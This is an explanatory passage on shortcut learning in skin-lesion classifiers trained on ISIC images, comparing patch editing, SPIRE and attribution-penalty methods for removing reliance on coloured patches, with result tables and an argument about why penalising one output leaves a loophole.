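Nauta and colleagues trained a standard network, VGG16, on the ISIC images, then edited the test images by pasting patches beside malignant lesions and replacing the patches in benign images with generated skin. They also trained a second classifier on images in which they had replaced every patch with generated skin. The table shows the share of correct answers.

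| Test images | Original classifier | Classifier trained without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, unedited | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign with a patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch replaced by skin | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |

Pasting a patch onto images of malignant lesions made the original classifier miss most of them, even though the team had excluded images in which the patch overlapped the lesion. Filling the same area with generated skin had no comparable effect, so the misses came from adding the patch, not from covering the skin.

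Comparing only unedited images would have exaggerated the effect of patches on accuracy for benign lesions. The original classifier was 46 percentage points more accurate on benign images with patches than on those without, but removing the patches lowered its accuracy by only 21 points. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may be more common beside lesions that are obviously benign.

The second classifier also missed many more malignant lesions when they had patches, although its training images contained no patches, so it could not have learned to link them with either diagnosis. The team suggests that the patches were unfamiliar to the classifier. A drop in accuracy after patches are pasted in can therefore overstate how much a classifier has learned to rely on them.

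### SPIRE's test on the same images

Plumb and colleagues also tested SPIRE on ISIC images. ISIC doesn't include outlines of the patches, so they divided each image into small regions of similar colour, sorted the regions into nine clusters and decided by eye which clusters were patches. This procedure found patches with 86.7% recall and 99.0% precision. They then added edited copies in the same way as for runways and streets, so every image of a malignant lesion without a patch gained a copy with one.

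Over eight runs, SPIRE raised average precision on the balanced distribution from 71.0 to 76.4, while feature splitting lowered it to 68.0. SPIRE also reduced the average recall gap by 20.5% and the average hallucination gap by 39.0%. On the original mix of images, average precision rose from 78.3 to 78.8, a change much smaller than the variation between runs.

The balanced distribution requires malignant lesions with patches, but ISIC had too few for a reliable test. Plumb and colleagues therefore used edited images for this group, and they warn that this may have influenced the balanced average precision and the recall gap. SPIRE's training images had pasted patches beside malignant lesions, but real patches only beside benign ones. A classifier that learned to tell pasted patches from real ones could do well on this test and still miss a malignant lesion beside a real patch. The hallucination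 gap avoids this problem because it uses only benign lesions, which occur both with and without real patches.

### Penalising the use of a patch

Training can also discourage a classifier from using a patch without adding any edited images. The researcher marks the pixels that shouldn't matter, and training minimises

total error = prediction error + λ × attribution inside the marked area

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for an image with no marked area.

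Ross and colleagues measured attribution by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a pixel changes. They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. In a later comparison by Rieger and colleagues, the penalty raised accuracy on this task from 60.1% to 99.0%.

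Rieger and colleagues used a different kind of attribution for the ISIC images. Their method splits each output into the patch's contribution and the contribution of everything else, then pushes the patch's contribution towards zero. On images without patches, this raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89, slightly better than the 0.88 they got by leaving all the images with patches out of training. The gradient penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75, though memory limits had kept them from trying many settings for it.

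These ISIC results don't show whether the classifier would recognise a malignant lesion beside a patch, because the test images included no such lesions.

### Penalising one output or both

Hesse and colleagues tested this case with artificial patches. They used 1,168 ISIC images for training and 524 for testing, with equal numbers of benign and malignant images. They added a colourful patch to every benign training image but to none of the malignant ones. The network, a variant of ResNet-50 designed for training with attribution penalties, had one output for "benign" and one for "malignant".

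They compared three ways of training it:

- The first used no penalty.
- "Presence debiasing" penalised the patch's attribution for the correct label. Only benign images had patches, so in practice this penalised only the benign output.
- "Presence+absence debiasing" penalised the patch's attribution for both outputs. The attribution for the malignant output on a benign image is an example of the non-target attribution described earlier.

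The team doubled the weight of the single penalty to make the comparison fairer. The table shows average accuracy over five runs. The gaps, in percentage points, are calculated from these averages with "malignant" as the target.

| Test images | No penalty | Benign output penalised | Both outputs penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant with patch | 0% | 17% | 43% |
| Malignant without patch | 99% | 88% | 88% |
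| Benign with patch | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| Benign without patch | 4% | 66% | 74% |
| Average without patches | 51% | 77% | 81% |
| Recall gap | −99 | −71 | −45 |
| Hallucination gap | −96 | −30 | −17 |

Without a penalty, the classifier sorted images almost entirely by whether they had a patch. Penalising the benign output raised accuracy on images without patches from 51% to 77%, but when the researchers put patches on malignant lesions, the classifier classified only 17% of them as malignant. Penalising both outputs raised this to 43%.

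The classifier trained with both penalties averaged 81% on images without patches, the same as one trained on images with no added patches, but the two made different errors. The one trained without patches recognised 84% of benign lesions and 77% of malignant ones, while the penalised one recognised 74% and 88%. The penalised classifier was therefore more likely to label a lesion malignant when there was no patch, as expected if it still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. The equal averages don't show that the penalty removed the bias completely.

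### What the attribution maps revealed

Hesse and colleagues drew two attribution maps for a benign lesion with a patch, one for the benign output and one for the malignant output. Without a penalty, the patch dominated the benign map. After training with a penalty on the benign output, the patch had little effect in that map but was strongly negative in the malignant map, which means it was still lowering the malignant output. With penalties on both outputs, the patch had much less effect in either map.

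A researcher who checked only the map for the correct label would have missed this. On test images with the same bias as the training images, the patch accounted for 40% of the attribution without a penalty, 8% when only the benign output was penalised, and 7% when both outputs were. The last two figures are close, although one of those classifiers recognised more than twice as many malignant lesions with patches as the other.

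The team also added patches to malignant images to check that the negative attribution reflected a real effect. The average malignant output fell from −0.06 to −0.73.

### How the patch's effect can move between outputs

A classifier with two competing outputs predicts the class with the larger output, so its prediction depends only on the difference between the two. Suppose a patch adds 3 to the benign output and subtracts 3 from the malignant one. The table shows how these hypothetical effects could change under each penalty.

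| Effect of the patch | No penalty | Benign output penalised | Both outputs penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the benign output | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| On the malignant output | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| On malignant minus benign | −6 | −6 | 0 |

In the middle column, the patch has no effect on the benign output, so the penalty is zero. But the difference between the outputs still falls by 6, and every answer stays the same. Only using both penalties rules out any effect on the answer.

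Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give the general form of this argument. Adding the same function of the image to every output changes each output's gradient but leaves the softmax scores unchanged. In the example, subtracting 3 from both outputs whenever there is a patch turns the first column into the second. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the same problem in a VGG19 network. Altering the network made maps based on single pre-softmax outputs highlight the upper left corner whatever the image showed, but didn't change maps based on the softmax scores.

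This also clarifies the names "presence" and "absence" debiasing, because in a choice between two labels, using a patch as evidence for "benign" has the same effect on the answer as using its absence as evidence for "malignant". Penalizing one output left some reliance on the patch because the other output could still respond to it. The classifier didn't need to learn a separate rule about missing patches.

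In the experiment, the classifier with one penalty did better than the one with none, so the effect didn't move completely. One possible reason is that both outputs use the same earlier layers, so training may have reduced the benign output's response partly by weakening the features that detect patches.

Ross and colleagues' older penalty doesn't have this loophole, because it uses the probabilities after softmax and adds up their logarithms over all labels. Let D be the malignant output minus the benign one, and let p_b and p_m be the probabilities of the two labels. For two labels,

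gradient of (log p_b + log p_m) = (p_b − p_m) × gradient of D

The penalty therefore acts directly on the difference that determines the answer, except when the two probabilities are equal. Ross and colleagues chose the sum because it gave slightly more stable results, and they left penalties on specific labels for later work. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to their own method, but their experiment compares that method only with a penalty on the correct label's output, so it doesn't show that every earlier penalty would fail in the same way.

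### Would a classifier with one output have the same loophole?

Hesse and colleagues didn't test a classifier with a single output for "malignant", so what follows is inference. Such a classifier has no second output that could take over the patch's effect. A penalty on the size of the attribution, whatever its sign, would apply whether the patch raised or lowered the score. This should remove the loophole found in the two-output network.

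By the same reasoning, a researcher could correct a classifier with two outputs by penalising the attribution of the difference between them. This needs only one attribution map for each image, whereas calculating attributions for both outputs roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

Neither approach would guarantee that the classifier ignores the patch. Hesse and colleagues used an attribution method called Integrated Gradients, which adds up each pixel's effect as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. An attribution of zero means that the patch has the same effect as blank pixels, which may differ from the effect of skin. A classifier could therefore avoid the penalty and still give a higher malignancy score when skin replaces the patch.

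COCO classifiers score each label separately, but a related problem could arise with them. Most photographs of cats contain no tie. If a researcher calculated attributions only for the objects present in each photograph, training on these photographs would not penalise the classifier for lowering the "tie" score because of the cat. The penalty would have to apply to the "tie" output on COCO's approximately 3,200 photographs of cats without ties. It wouldn't need photographs of ties with cats, just as Hesse and colleagues' penalty needed no malignant lesions with patches, which is an advantage over methods that depend on those rare combinations.

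The available results for COCO are less encouraging. In Plumb and colleagues' controlled experiment, the attribution penalties of Ross and colleagues and of Rieger and colleagues both failed on negative patterns, though the tuning favoured positive ones. Plumb and colleagues suggest that such penalties may interfere with learning, or may change the gradient at one image without changing the predictions for images that differ more than slightly from it.

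### Other networks and weaker biases

Hesse and colleagues repeated the experiment with the bias in only half of the training images, which is closer to the real ISIC collection, and with a vision transformer. The table shows average accuracy on images without patches and on a reversed test in which only the malignant lesions had patches.

| Experiment | Test images | No penalty | Benign output penalised | Both outputs penalised |
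|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Without patches | 51% | 77% | 81% |
| Main experiment | Reversed | 2% | 41% | 59% |
| Bias in half of the images | Without patches | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Bias in half of the images | Reversed | 41% | 46% | 64% |
| Vision transformer | Without patches | 62% | 71% | 74% |
| Vision transformer | Reversed | 16% | 56% | 60% |

With the weaker bias, all three classifiers did about equally well on images without patches and differed only on the reversed test. A hospital that tested its software only on images without patches would therefore have no reason to suspect a problem. Penalising just the benign output improved the reversed result by 5 points, compared with 23 points for penalising both outputs.

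For the vision transformer, the second penalty added only 3 or 4 points. This gain is weaker evidence that the second penalty helps, because the averages for the classifier with both penalties varied by about 3 points between runs in the main experiment.

### How much reliance remains

Even with both penalties, the main classifier missed 57% of malignant lesions with patches, compared with 12% of those without. Unfamiliarity may explain some of that difference, since Nauta and colleagues' second classifier also did much worse with patches it had never seen in training. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier without the bias but didn't test it on malignant lesions with patches. That test would help show how much of the drop comes from learned reliance. Unfamiliarity is less likely to explain the improvement in detection from 17% to 43%, because both classifiers trained on the same patches.

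The strength of the penalty, λ, may also matter. The team chose the value that worked best on images without bias, and a different value might have worked better for malignant lesions with patches. Choosing λ for those lesions would require images of them, which the real collection lacks.

Real patches are harder to mark than artificial ones. Hesse and colleagues added the patches themselves, so they knew exactly where each one was, and they extended the marked area by 10 pixels to include the edges. Nauta and colleagues found that the masks Rieger and colleagues had made for real patches didn't always cover them completely. If the penalty missed a patch's coloured rim, the classifier could still use the rim.
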